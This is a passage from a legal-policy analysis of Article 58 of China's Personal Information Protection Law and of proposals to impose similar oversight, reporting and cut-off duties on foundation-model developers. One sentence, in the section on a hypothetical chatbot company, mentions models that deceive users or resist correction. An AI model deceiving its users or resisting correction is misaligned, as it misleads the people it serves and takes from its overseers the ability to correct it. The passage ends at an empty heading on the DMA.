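# Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law as a template for duties on foundation-model providers

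## What does Article 58 require, and of which companies?

Since 1 November 2021, Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has required very large internet platforms to set up an independent oversight body, write fair platform rules, stop serving serious violators and publish social responsibility reports. Chinese legal scholars have drafted proposals for similar special duties on the companies behind foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that chatbots and many other products run on.

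The PIPL is China's general privacy statute, and it regulates whoever decides why and how to use personal information. *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2021), an English version of the law, calls that party a "personal information handler"; the EU term is "controller". Personal information means any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, except irreversibly anonymised information. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer products or services to people in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of personal information and online services, coordinates enforcement, and other ministries enforce the law within their own fields.

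A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Chinese texts often call it a "large model". Chinese drafts for an AI statute, such as the unofficial Model AI Law, distinguish the developer, who researches and trains AI, from the provider, who offers it to users. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both, while a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is only a provider. The PIPL has neither category. Whether Article 58 applies to a company depends on whether it handles personal information, on what scale, and through what kind of service.

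### The four duties

The first draft of the PIPL, from October 2020, did not include this article. The Standing Committee of China's legislature added it in stages, according to the committee reports in the official edition of the law, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021). In April 2021 some government departments and experts asked for stronger duties on very large platforms, and the drafting committee proposed an article covering the oversight body, the cut-off duty and the reports. The duty to write fair rules followed that summer, and the compliance system was added only in the last days before the vote.

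Under the final text, the company must build a compliance system for personal information in line with state rules. It must also set up an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise how it protects that information. This supervision is for the benefit of users, who cannot look inside the company themselves. Article 58 contains almost nothing on how the body should work. *Data Compliance as a Social Responsibility of Gatekeepers*, a law-firm note by Koh, Dai and Zhang (2022), lists the gaps: the criteria for choosing outside members, the exact scope of their work, whom they report to, and how far their powers go. It takes "external" to mean non-employees, and warns against asking members to supervise the people who set their pay. Yin Yuhan (尹玉涵, 2025), in *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理*, an article on how to interpret Article 58, adopts a stricter test from the legislative official Yang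 Heqing. Under that test, an outside member resembles an outside company director, with no other post in the organisation and no tie that could affect independent judgement.

The company must also write platform rules that follow the principles of openness, fairness and impartiality. The rules must set standards for how sellers, app makers and other providers on the platform handle personal information. These requirements give customers some protection against careless sellers, and sellers some protection against the platform. The Standing Committee added the principles in response to some departments and experts, who had argued that big internet companies should treat the businesses on their platforms fairly and reasonably when writing privacy rules. Yin Yuhan gives an example of such rules from the payment app Alipay, which hosts small apps called mini-programs. A mini-program that collects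 data it does not need, tricks users into entering it or resells it can face penalties ranging from a warning to termination. Since 1 February 2026 a separate regulation, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家互联网信息办公室's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), has applied the same principles to the rules of online trading platforms, including their privacy rules. Its definition of a trading platform has no size threshold, so this part of Article 58 no longer applies only to the largest platforms, at least in online trade.

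If a provider on the platform seriously violates laws or administrative regulations in handling personal information, the company must stop serving it. This protects the provider's customers and gives the platform some of the regulator's enforcement work. Counterfeit goods or false advertising, however grave, do not trigger this duty unless the seller has also mishandled personal information. Article 58 does not define "serious" or specify what stopping service involves. Yin Yuhan would weigh the amount and sensitivity of the data, the purpose and method of handling, the provider's intent and the harm done. Stopping service could mean blocking a link, disabling downloads or removing an app from a store, depending on the case.

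Finally, the company must regularly publish a social responsibility report on personal information protection and accept public supervision. Users are again the main beneficiaries, along with anyone outside the company who wants to check its conduct. The PIPL sets neither the interval nor the contents. The State Council, China's cabinet, supplied both in its Network Data Security Management Regulations of 2024, in Chinese 国务院's *网络数据安全管理条例*, in force since 1 January 2025. A large network platform must publish a report every year. The report must cover at least three matters:

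- the company's protective measures and their results;
- how it dealt with individuals' requests to exercise their rights, for instance to see or delete their data;
- how the mainly external oversight body did its work.

Chinese scholars often call Article 58 the "gatekeeper clause", though the word is not in the law, and they disagree about whose conduct the oversight body and the reports concern. Some think they concern the platform's own use of data. Others, including Yin Yuhan, treat all four duties as parts of a single job, in which the platform acts as a private deputy regulator and watches the businesses that use it. The legislative record fits this second view poorly. Members of the Standing Committee asked for the compliance system so that large platforms would strengthen their *internal* compliance, and the annual report has to cover the company's own handling of individuals' requests.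 More likely, oversight and reporting include the platform's own conduct, while the rules and the cut-off duty concern those who trade on it. On that reading, a company with no sellers or apps on its service would still have something to report on, but no one to write rules for or cut off.

### Which companies it covers

Article 58 applies to a personal information handler that provides important internet platform services, has a very large number of users, and runs complex types of business. The article sets no numerical threshold. The final law changed "basic" platform services, the wording in the April 2021 draft, to "important" ones, and the published reports give no reason for the change.

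The 2024 Regulations come closest to a definition. There, a large network platform is a network platform that has

- at least 50 million registered users *or* at least 10 million monthly active users;
- complex types of business; and
- data handling with an important effect on matters such as national security, the economy and people's livelihoods.

Only the two user counts are alternatives. A service with 60 million registered users and one simple function could still fall outside.

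The State Council was defining its own term, not the class of companies in Article 58. The two surely overlap, since the annual report has to describe the work of the body that Article 58 requires. The user counts are therefore a reasonable working threshold for Article 58, though an inferred one.

The other two conditions are much vaguer. Yin Yuhan takes "important" to mean that the platform sits at a control point from which one company can oversee many others, and gives app stores, mobile operating systems and apps that host mini-programs as examples. On this reading, market share and turnover don't matter. A business might count as complex if it has several lines, or if it hosts other companies' services while also competing with them. Yin Yuhan accepts that nobody can now establish why the legislators added the complexity condition, and would give it the least weight of the three. A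 public list of the companies covered would remove much of the uncertainty. Regulators planned one in a November 2025 draft, which Cooley's *中国年末发布多项网络与数据安全重要法规征求意见稿* (2025) summarised. The CAC has since merged that draft into a newer one.

### Penalties

Article 58 has no penalties of its own, so the PIPL's general penalties in Article 66 apply to a breach. Regulators can warn the company, order it to correct its conduct, confiscate unlawful income, and suspend or shut down an app that handles personal information illegally. If the company refuses to correct its conduct, it faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and the staff directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

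In serious cases, regulators at provincial level or above can fine the company up to 50 million yuan or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover. The 5% limit is the higher of the two for very large platforms, whose turnover exceeds 1 billion yuan. Regulators can also halt the company's business and ask the competent authority to revoke its licences. The staff responsible face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan and can be banned from senior posts.

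A platform that skips its annual report is treated the same way, because the 2024 Regulations refer breaches of that duty back to the PIPL and related statutes. Yin Yuhan recommends that regulators begin with a formal interview, which Article 64 of the PIPL allows, and keep fines in reserve, because the duties are so loosely defined that an authority could easily punish lawful conduct.

### A chatbot with 12 million monthly users

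Suppose a Chinese company trains its own model and offers it to the public as a chatbot with 12 million monthly active users. Neither the PIPL nor the 2024 Regulations specifically address whether Article 58 applies to chatbots, so the answer depends on whether the company meets the article's conditions.

| Condition | Does the chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Handles personal information for purposes the company sets | Clearly, if it keeps accounts and conversations |
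| Very many users | Clearly, on the 2024 figure of 10 million a month |
| Is an internet platform | Arguable |
| Has complex types of business | Arguable |
| Is important, with major effects on the country | Arguable |

Whether Article 58 covers a chatbot company depends mostly on the meaning of "platform". The 2024 Regulations define a *large* network platform but not a network platform. Their chapter on platforms offers a clue, since it begins with the third-party products and services that connect to one. A chatbot that only answers its own users has no such third parties. Outside that chapter, a general article requires providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data. This separate treatment suggests that offering a chatbot does not by itself make a company a platform. If the company opens a store where outside developers offer their own assistants or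 plug-ins to the chatbot's users, it hosts other businesses much as an app store does, and the rules and cut-off duties can apply to those developers.

Complexity also depends on the product. A chatbot that only offers conversation looks like one type of business, but it is hard to deny that one with shopping, payments and a developer store meets the complexity condition. Importance is the least predictable condition, since no text defines a measure for it. Twelve million users are less than 1% of China's population, but a chatbot that hospitals or banks relied on might matter far more than its user count suggests. On balance, the plain chatbot probably falls outside Article 58, while the version with a developer store has a fair chance of falling within it.

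People who use the model through other firms' products cannot simply be added to the company's user count either. Suppose a bank sends customers' questions to the model and decides for itself what happens to the data. Under the PIPL's definitions, the bank is the handler and the model company is an "entrusted person", which must keep the data secure and help the bank meet its obligations. Article 58 applies to handlers, so a developer could supply the model for services with hundreds of millions of users without being the handler of most of their data.

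The CAC's newer draft rules, published on 7 August 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026), would cover "large personal information handlers", which need not be platforms. A company would qualify if it handled the personal information of at least 10 million people, offered important online services or several lines of business involving such information, and had an important effect on national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. The chatbot company would very likely meet the 10 million threshold, but whether its effect on the country was important enough would be a matter of judgement. According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), a company would assess itself and apply for the status, and the national regulator would decide and publish a list. A company on that list would need an oversight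 committee even if it hosted nobody else's products, which goes beyond the wording of Article 58.

Even if a chatbot company met every condition, it would owe these duties only for personal information. Its oversight body could ask how long the company keeps conversations, whether it trains on them, and what it does when a user wants them deleted. The body could also investigate if the model repeated a private phone number from its training data. Article 58 would give it no mandate to examine whether the model gives dangerous chemistry advice, deceives its users or resists correction. The company would have to cut off a plug-in maker that seriously broke the law by harvesting users' contacts, but Article 58 would not require it to cut off one that used the model to write malware.

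Separate rules cover some of these matters. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes a filing with the local CAC office for generative AI services, a duty to use lawful foundation models and training data, and regular security checks on models. If a service generates illegal content, the provider must stop it at once and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model.

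## How has Article 58 worked on internet platforms?

Three years after the PIPL took effect, Yin Yuhan found that most of its rules of conduct were in practical use, but that Article 58, which is abstractly worded, was not. The CAC published its first detailed draft on the oversight body only in September 2025. The CAC has since merged that draft with another, and as of early December 2026 no final version seems to have appeared.

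### The years without detailed rules

Regulators tried early on to specify the duties of very large platforms. In October 2021, just before the PIPL took effect, two draft guidelines proposed grading platforms by size and giving the largest ones heavier responsibilities. Yin Yuhan still cited both as drafts in 2025. An early version of the Network Data Security Management Regulations would have required regulators to review the largest platforms' privacy rules and any major changes to them, but the State Council left this out of the final text. Another draft, which regulators never issued, would have required app stores and phone makers to vet apps' privacy rules, keep lists of risky apps and log sensitive behaviour.

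A platform therefore had to judge for itself whether Article 58 covered it, whom to appoint and what to publish. The general rules developed faster. For instance, any company that handles data on more than 10 million people must now audit its compliance every two years.

In December 2018, before the law existed, Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, launched a white paper on privacy and invited 14 industry experts and scholars to serve as privacy observers. Yin Yuhan regards them as a prototype of the outside oversight body that Article 58 requires. Tencent picked the observers itself and had no duty under Article 58 to answer them. Yin wants a broader and more active body, with members from technology, economics, law, philosophy, sociology and ethics, and a role in writing platform rules and handling major data incidents.

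Some platforms had also been policing other companies' data practices before the law required it. Alipay, Xiaomi's app store and Tencent's open platform all had rules stricter than the legal minimum. Article 58 made this voluntary practice compulsory for the largest platforms, but the rules these companies had already written can hardly be counted as its effect.

The social responsibility report is the easiest part of Article 58 for outsiders to check. Minimum contents for the report have been required only since January 2025, when the 2024 Regulations came into force. A company could meet those requirements without disclosing how many sellers or apps it had warned or cut off. The requirements also set no common measures, so readers may struggle to compare platforms.

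Yin Yuhan proposes that the reports focus on what a company does beyond its legal duties, such as privacy technology, the handling of security incidents, public lectures and research funding. Information about incidents would help readers judge a platform. Lectures and research grants are easy to list, but they don't show that the company deletes data when a user asks.

### The committee draft of September 2025

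The CAC released draft provisions on "personal information protection supervision committees" on 12 September 2025 (Clifford Chance, *China consults on the Provisions on the Establishment of Personal Information Protection*, 2025). Article 58 requires these oversight bodies (MLex, *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms*, 2025). The draft covered outside members' qualifications, terms of office and dismissal, as well as the committees' powers and reports to regulators.

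China Daily reported that a committee would have at least seven members, at least two-thirds of them outsiders. The outsiders could hold no other job at the platform and would need professional knowledge of personal information protection.

The committee would meet at least once every three months and issue opinions. The platform would have to deal with each opinion within 10 working days. If the platform did not act on an opinion and the committee found its reasons invalid, the matter could go to the provincial internet regulator.

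This procedure may be the draft's most useful addition. Article 58 requires the body to supervise the company but gives it no way to make the company respond. Under the draft, the company would have a deadline to respond, and the committee would have somewhere to take a dispute. The committee's leverage would still come mainly from the regulator. The Caixin opinion piece *External Supervision Looms Over China’s Big Tech* (2025) presented the plan as Beijing's latest step to discipline its technology giants, through supervisors inside the companies.

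### The platform draft of November 2025

Two months later the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security published a separate draft on how large platforms protect personal information, with comments due by 22 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* includes an unofficial translation.

The criteria for the planned list of major platforms largely followed the 2024 Regulations. Regulators could also add criteria, so a company just below the user thresholds could still be listed.

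The draft required each platform to appoint a personal information protection officer from its management. The officer had to be a Chinese national with at least five years' experience in the field and no right of permanent residence abroad. The officer could veto decisions on handling personal information and contact regulators directly. On paper, a veto is a much stronger check than a committee's opinion, although the officer would be one of the company's own managers.

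The platform would also have to store personal information collected in China in data centres there. The person in charge of each centre would have to meet the same nationality and residence requirements. Article 58 does not regulate where a company keeps its data. Geopolitechs attributes such rules to concerns about data security, foreign legal claims on data and state control of critical infrastructure. It expects companies with their own cloud businesses, such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, to benefit. It also concludes that Western companies could no longer send personal data directly from China to headquarters. That seems too strong, since the draft allowed transfers abroad that followed China's data-export rules.

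Regulators could force a platform to hire outside auditors after repeated unlawful data exports, or after a security incident that exposed data on more than a million people (100,000 if the data was sensitive). If they judged a platform unable to keep personal information safe, they could make it use an approved third-party data centre.

### The merged draft of August 2026

The CAC combined the two 2025 drafts before either was finalised. It released the combined draft of 50 articles in August 2026 (summarised in China Daily, 2026) and took comments until 7 September. Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) called it a further step in implementing the PIPL's "gatekeeper" provision. Reed Smith expected the CAC to finalise the draft soon.

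The minimum committee size and share of outsiders stayed the same. Much else changed:

| Matter | 2025 drafts | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Very large platforms | Large handlers of personal information, whether or not they run a platform |
| Listing | Regulators compile a list | Companies apply, and regulators decide and publish a list |
| Officer's background | Manager, Chinese national, five years' experience | Manager |
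| Officer's power | Veto over data decisions | Advice, with a right to report to the regulator |
| Data centre | In China, with a Chinese national in charge | In China, with a Chinese national as the operator's legal representative or actual controller |

Under the CAC's 2026 draft, regulators are to press companies that should apply for listing but have not. A listed company can ask to be removed once it has not met the conditions for listing for six months in a row.

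The clearest retreat in the new text is that the officer loses the veto. The officer takes part in decisions, warns about risky ones, and can go to the provincial regulator if the company ignores that advice without good reason. The officer must also report regularly to the oversight committee, which would give the outsiders a steady source of information from inside the company.

The CAC's draft also adds detail to some of the other Article 58 duties. Only companies that provide platform services would have to set data rules for sellers and app makers. If such a company found a serious violation by a seller or app maker, it would have to act immediately, for example by ending its service to that business. It would also have to report the case to the regulator, which is a new requirement. The article on this duty still does not define "serious". The social responsibility report would be due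 in the first half of each year and would have to describe, among other things, how the company organises and manages data protection.

New deadlines could make those reports more informative. A company would normally have 30 working days to transfer a user's data elsewhere on request, and 15 working days to explain why it could not delete data. According to Reed Smith, complaints would also have a limit of 15 working days. If the regulator asked for the figures, a report could then state how often the company had met each deadline.

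### Can overseers chosen by the company hold it to account?

In 2022 Koh, Dai and Zhang warned companies against asking outside members to supervise the people who set those members' pay. The 2026 draft would leave that conflict largely in place. China Briefing, a business site run by the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, notes that the company would vet, appoint and pay the committee's members. The board, or another decision-making body, would approve the standard for their allowances. A fixed standard would make it harder to reward one friendly member, but the company would still decide how much the whole group earns.

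Other provisions in the draft are meant to limit the company's influence. Outside members must have no affiliation with the company, and one of them must chair the committee. The company has six months from its listing to set up the committee. The committee must base its operating rules on requirements that the CAC has attached to the draft, and the CAC would receive the rules and the members' details. The company must also run security background checks on outside members, though these probably have more to do with state security than with independence from management.

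The committee's remit is much clearer than in Article 58. China Briefing lists the matters it would supervise, including:

- major changes to platform rules and privacy rules;
- sensitive data and children's data;
- security incidents, audits and exports of data;
- automated decisions that use personal information;
- users' requests and complaints;
- the work of the personal information protection officer.

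A list of topics does not guarantee the committee access to documents or a reply from management. The September 2025 draft addressed the reply by setting a 10-day deadline and providing a route to the provincial regulator. Neither China Briefing nor Reed Smith mentions these two provisions when describing the 2026 draft. If the CAC has dropped them, the committee will have less power to do its job, even though that job is more clearly defined than before.

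The regulator would have a firmer hold over the committee. The company would have to send the CAC a report on the committee's work in the first quarter of each year. Regulators could also order a company to dissolve a committee that failed to function properly. That threat might discourage companies from appointing members who never object, but it could also make members careful not to displease the regulator. On balance, the draft would make members somewhat more independent of management and much more answerable to the state. None of these safeguards would give users a say in choosing the members.

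### Enforcement

It is unclear whether any regulator has punished a company for lacking an oversight body or failing to publish a report. Yin Yuhan writes that regulators could impose penalties under Article 58, but cites no case in which they did.

Chinese regulators do enforce the country's data protection laws more broadly. Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, studied penalties by the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry concentrates on how app developers collect and use data, while the CAC and local agencies rely on catch-all provisions to regulate data handlers. Article 58 may have stayed in the background partly because a regulator that can use a broad provision has little need to argue over what counts as an "important" platform.

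In the most severe penalty Wang describes, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.026 billion yuan in 2022. It also fined DiDi's chairman and president 1 million yuan each, the PIPL's maximum for an individual. The penalties resulted from a cybersecurity review. They are good evidence that the CAC will punish a very large platform over data, but not that it enforces the special duties in Article 58.

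The 2026 draft would make those duties easier to enforce. At present a regulator would first have to show that Article 58 covered the company, and then that a loosely worded duty required more than the company had done. With a published list and fixed deadlines, the regulator could check whether a listed company had formed its committee within six months and published its report by the end of June. Reed Smith lists the measures regulators could then take, including inspections, formal interviews and correction orders. If the company still did not comply, they could make it hand its data to an approved third-party data centre, and the PIPL's fines would remain available.

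## How do Chinese scholars turn Article 58 into duties for model developers?

The closest AI equivalent of Article 58 is Article 43 of the Model AI Law, an unofficial draft statute. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, published version 1.0 in August 2023, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 43 places six special duties on anyone who researches and develops a foundation model. They include all four Article 58 duties, extended beyond personal information.

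### Article 43 beside Article 58

The numbers in the right-hand column follow the order of the six duties in Article 43.

| Matter | Article 58, for very large platforms | Article 43, for foundation-model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Compliance system for personal information | Systems for managing security risks (1), and the model and its data (2) |
| Rules for others | Open, fair and impartial platform rules on personal information | Open, fair and impartial rules of use that set out each party's obligations; no abuse of a dominant market position (3) |
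| Helping others comply | No such duty | Assist other developers and providers (4) |
| Cutting off violators | Stop serving businesses that seriously break the law in handling personal information | Take measures such as stopping service against developers and providers that severely violate the AI law (5) |
| Outside oversight body | Supervises the protection of personal information | Supervises the research and development of the model (6) |
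| Social responsibility report | Regular, on personal information protection | Every year, on no stated subject (6) |

Version 1.0 never mentions the PIPL, so the borrowing is an inference from the wording. Its Article 43 has a counterpart to each of the four duties in Article 58, and that set is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. A single shared phrase, such as "openness, fairness and impartiality", would be weak evidence because other Chinese platform rules use it too.

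The outside body's role changes most. Because it would supervise research and development, it could examine whether a model is dangerous or deceptive, which is outside its mandate under Article 58. It could also start earlier, because a developer would owe the Article 43 duties while the model was still in training, before it had any users. The risks the developer must manage include threats to national security, the public interest and economic order.

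Article 43 also has a wider trigger than Article 58 for cutting off a business, namely a severe violation of the AI law. Because Article 14 of the draft requires all AI activities to comply with other laws too, Article 43 would probably cover the malware-writing plug-in maker that Article 58 does not. The duty concerns other developers and providers, not ordinary users, whom the draft defines separately.

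Other articles of version 1.0 specify how developers must help downstream companies. For example, if a user of a loan-advice app demands an explanation of a decision, the company selling the app must respond, and the developer of the underlying model must cooperate. The developer must also share its risk records, as far as trade secrets allow. If the model turns out to have caused a security incident in one app, the developer must immediately notify the other providers and suspend or take down the product until it solves the problem.

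In Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of expert comments, Qiheng Chen argued that this help would prevent developers from using contract terms or trade-secret claims to evade responsibility. Chen also wrote that the draft recognises the "gate-keeper" role of foundation-model companies, though the draft does not use that word. The ban on abusing market dominance gives this description little support, because Article 14 already forbids everyone to use advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic practices.

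### Gaps and penalties in version 1.0

Article 43 has no size threshold, and version 1.0 does not define a foundation model. The draft's definition of a developer includes individuals and covers labelling data as well as training and optimising models. Read literally, the article would require a university laboratory with a small general-purpose model to set up an outside oversight body. A start-up that fine-tuned another company's model could not be sure whether it had to do so too. Chen objected that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers may lack the resources for continuous compliance.

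The draft has no rules on the outside members' qualifications or pay, or on what management must do with their findings. It is also unclear about who writes the annual report. Article 58 lists the oversight body and the report separately and has the company publish the report, while Article 43 of the draft puts both in a single item. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the English translation, took this to mean that the independent body would issue the report. The developer is more likely to be the author, since every other item in the list is something the developer must do. The difference matters because outside members could publish criticism that a company would leave out of its own report.

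The penalties for breaching Article 43 closely follow the PIPL's. The fines in yuan for companies and their staff are the same, but the turnover-based maximum for serious cases is 4% of the previous year's turnover instead of 5%.

Two other provisions affect how much these fines would matter. A developer that neglected its duties would have to compensate anyone its AI harmed, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. But a company whose compliance work passed an official evaluation could escape administrative punishment altogether. Companies might well come to care more about this evaluation than about the oversight body's opinion.

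### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The team's second version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), appeared in April 2024. Later that year, Zhou Hui (周辉, 2024) summarised its duties for foundation-model developers in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how foundation-model platforms manage safety risks. Developers must set up systems for managing risks, models and data, so that they commit the necessary resources to safety, and they must deal effectively with violations by those who use their platform. These duties resemble the internal systems and the cut-off duty in version 1.0. Zhou Hui mentions neither the outside body nor the social responsibility report, but the summary ends with "and so on", so version 2.0 may still include them.

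Zhou Hui also described version 2.0 in Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays on AI legislation. Version 2.0 offers tax credits to developers and providers that invest in safety, and lighter liability for some free open-source AI. To support the industry further, Zhou Hui suggested reducing the personal-information duties that apply during the development of foundation models. This suggestion is odd alongside duties that seem to come from a privacy law. The drafters were apparently more interested in Article 58's mechanisms for supervising powerful companies than in its original purpose of protecting personal information.

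Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, at a forum on AI and the rule of law. In *智能向善的新解法*, a report for the newspaper Legal Daily, Yang Xingfang (杨幸芳, 2025) highlighted two additions: ethical governance throughout a technology's life, and regular reassessment of policy. The abstract of Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025) also mentions a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI, third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It does not mention foundation models or an outside oversight body, but an abstract is unlikely to list every article. Whistleblower protection could serve part of the purpose of an oversight body, since employees may already know about problems that outside members would have to discover.

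### Zhou Hui's reasons for regulating the developer

Zhou Hui's 2024 article relies on the term "foundation-model platform", meaning digital infrastructure that packages a foundation model and offers it to end users, developers and companies that build applications. The term makes a model developer look much more like the companies that Article 58 regulates.

The argument for giving such a platform special duties starts with its knowledge of the model and its control over it. A company that trains and runs a model understands its weaknesses better than a regulator does and can respond faster. It can improve the training data or adjust the algorithm, which nobody downstream can easily do. Applications built on the model also inherit its defects, so fixing the model can protect many products.

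Zhou Hui doubts that companies will use this position well on their own. They have strong commercial reasons to stop plainly illegal output and privacy leaks, which drive users away and invite penalties. Subtle bias and content that is hard to verify are expensive to control and rarely hurt the business in the short term. As long as users do not protest, a company may leave the underlying fault in the model.

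Outside experts do not currently solve this problem. Zhou Hui notes that Baidu's Paddle platform has independent experts on its technical and ethics committees, and that OpenAI asks outsiders to probe its models for risks. But such experts may lack the power and resources to influence a company's decisions. The same criticism applies to Article 43 of Zhou Hui's own draft, which creates an outside body without giving it any powers.

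The article's main remedies are:

- **Binding law.** Legislators would turn vague ethical principles into legal duties and technical standards, with version 2.0 as a reference.
- **Supervision by society.** Government and industry associations would jointly set up bodies of experts, scholars and consumer representatives to inspect platforms regularly and pass on public concerns.
- **Better audits.** Third-party auditors would work to detailed standards on matters such as privacy and fairness, and publish their results.
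- **Tax relief.** Companies would get tax credits for safety spending that met national standards, with the incentives aimed at problems they tend to neglect.

The plan for supervision by society is the clearest improvement on Article 43. Developers would not choose their own overseers, whereas the CAC's latest draft still has the weakness of letting large handlers of personal information choose theirs. However, Zhou Hui does not say whether the supervising bodies could demand internal documents or delay a model's release. Without such powers, they might have as little influence as the experts whose position Zhou criticises.

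The tax credits are meant to offset the cost of safety research. Zhou Hui cites a 2023 statement in which nearly 20 AI scientists and governance experts called on developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. That would be a heavy burden for companies whose research is already expensive. To receive the credits, a company would have to disclose truthfully how much it had spent and on what, giving the government more detail than the public.

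None of this reasoning cites Article 58 or the EU's Digital Markets Act, so the link to Article 58 is an inference from the draft's wording. Zhou Hui does call foundation-model platforms gatekeepers of the digital technology market, quoting a 2023 article by Yu Xingzhong, Zheng Ge and Ding Xiaodong.

Zhou Hui also draws on two other articles from 2023. Zhou cites Zhang Linghan's article for the point that foundation models directly affect how rights and duties are divided among parties, and therefore need their own regulation. Zhang Xin's article is the source for the idea of an industry chain in which companies offer models as a service. Both points help explain why a law should treat the developer separately from the app maker, but they could support many kinds of duty and don't depend on Article 58 or the DMA.

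### The Scholars' Draft and "critical AI"

Zhang Linghan helped write a rival proposal, the Scholars' Draft (in English, Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2024), which a group of seven experts released in March 2024. It does have a threshold for foundation models, which count as "critical AI" once they reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The draft gives no figures, but regulators would identify critical AI and announce the results, so a company would know whether its model counted. The category also includes AI in critical infrastructure and AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity.

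Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a specialised security department and tell the regulator who is responsible for it. They would assess security risks at least once a year, tell users about the risks they found and prepare an emergency plan. Regulators would carry out their own assessments and random inspections, and could commission outside audits when necessary.

The group's proposal requires neither an outside oversight body nor a social responsibility report. Outside experts would sit on a committee that advises the regulators. The proposed duties look less like Article 58 than like the rules in China's Cybersecurity Law for operators of critical infrastructure, which also require a dedicated security department and a yearly assessment. This is again an inference from similar provisions. The group copied the PIPL's penalties more closely than Zhou Hui's team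 did, including the 5% maximum fine and the possible ban from senior posts.

The draft's liability rules keep part of the cut-off duty. If a company built its own AI on a foundation model and broke the law, that company would normally be liable. The foundation model's provider would share the liability if it knew, or should have known, about the violation and failed to act. A provider would therefore cut off a customer mainly to avoid sharing liability. Open-source models are exempt from this rule. The draft also requires the provider to sign an agreement with those who build on its model, covering permitted uses, risk handling and liability.

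In the 2024 collection of essays, Zhang Linghan argued that limiting stricter duties to a few systems, classed as critical AI, would let ordinary developers innovate with fewer rules to follow while China was still catching up with the leaders. The proposal also exempts scientific research, which version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would have made subject to oversight by an outside body.

In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues contrast the Model AI Law's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the more flexible tiers of the Scholars' Draft. This characterization fits the Model AI Law's permit system, under which companies need approval to develop or offer any AI on an official list. It fits Article 43 less well, because version 1.0 relies partly on outsiders and public reporting to supervise foundation models, while the Scholars' Draft leaves almost all supervision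 to the state.

### What became of the proposals

Neither draft has become law. The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to submit an AI bill to the legislature, and the legislature's Standing Committee included AI in its 2024 work plan. As of late 2026, China had no dedicated AI law. Wang Yi (王怡, 2026) writes in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that AI rules are scattered across many statutes, with gaps and duplication, and calls for a single law.

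Scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into Chinese legislation, but the PIPL's history is a reason not to assume they will. Webster recalls that a CASS team wrote a draft privacy law in 2005 at the government's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of the team's text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

Legislators have meanwhile added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the revised law has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), the new article promises state support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethics rules. The newspaper does not mention outside oversight bodies or company reports.

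The rules now in force cover only parts of Article 43. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must respond with steps ranging from a warning to ending the service, keep records, and report the case to the regulator. This requirement resembles the cut-off duty but applies to those who offer a service to the public, whether or not they developed the model. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) describes exemptions in the current system for open-source releases and purely academic use.

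The ethics rules translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order or health. But ethics review is a poor substitute for the body in Article 43. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law required both, in separate articles, so its drafters evidently did not think one could replace the other.

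Industry standards do not fill the gap either. In July 2025 the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会) published *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南*, a voluntary compliance guide for general-purpose large models. People from companies such as Ant Group and China Mobile, and from a state research academy, wrote it. The guide recommends an internal compliance team and lists 49 obligations, including the duty to act against users who break the law. It has no provision for an outside oversight body or a social responsibility report. A company may share the results of its impact assessments with interested parties it chooses.

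A national standard on the safety of generative AI services took effect in November 2025. CSET, an American research centre, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. For now, a Chinese model developer is most likely to acquire an outside oversight committee through the CAC's August 2026 draft, and that committee would supervise only the developer's handling of personal information.

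## Are foundation-model providers gatekeepers?

"Gatekeeper" can mean a company with so much power over a market that the law must restrain it, or a company that can stop other people's wrongdoing by refusing to serve them, a position the law makes use of. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses the first meaning and Article 58 mostly the second. Some model providers fit the second meaning, but only while customers have to reach the model through the provider's own servers.

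### The DMA's gatekeepers

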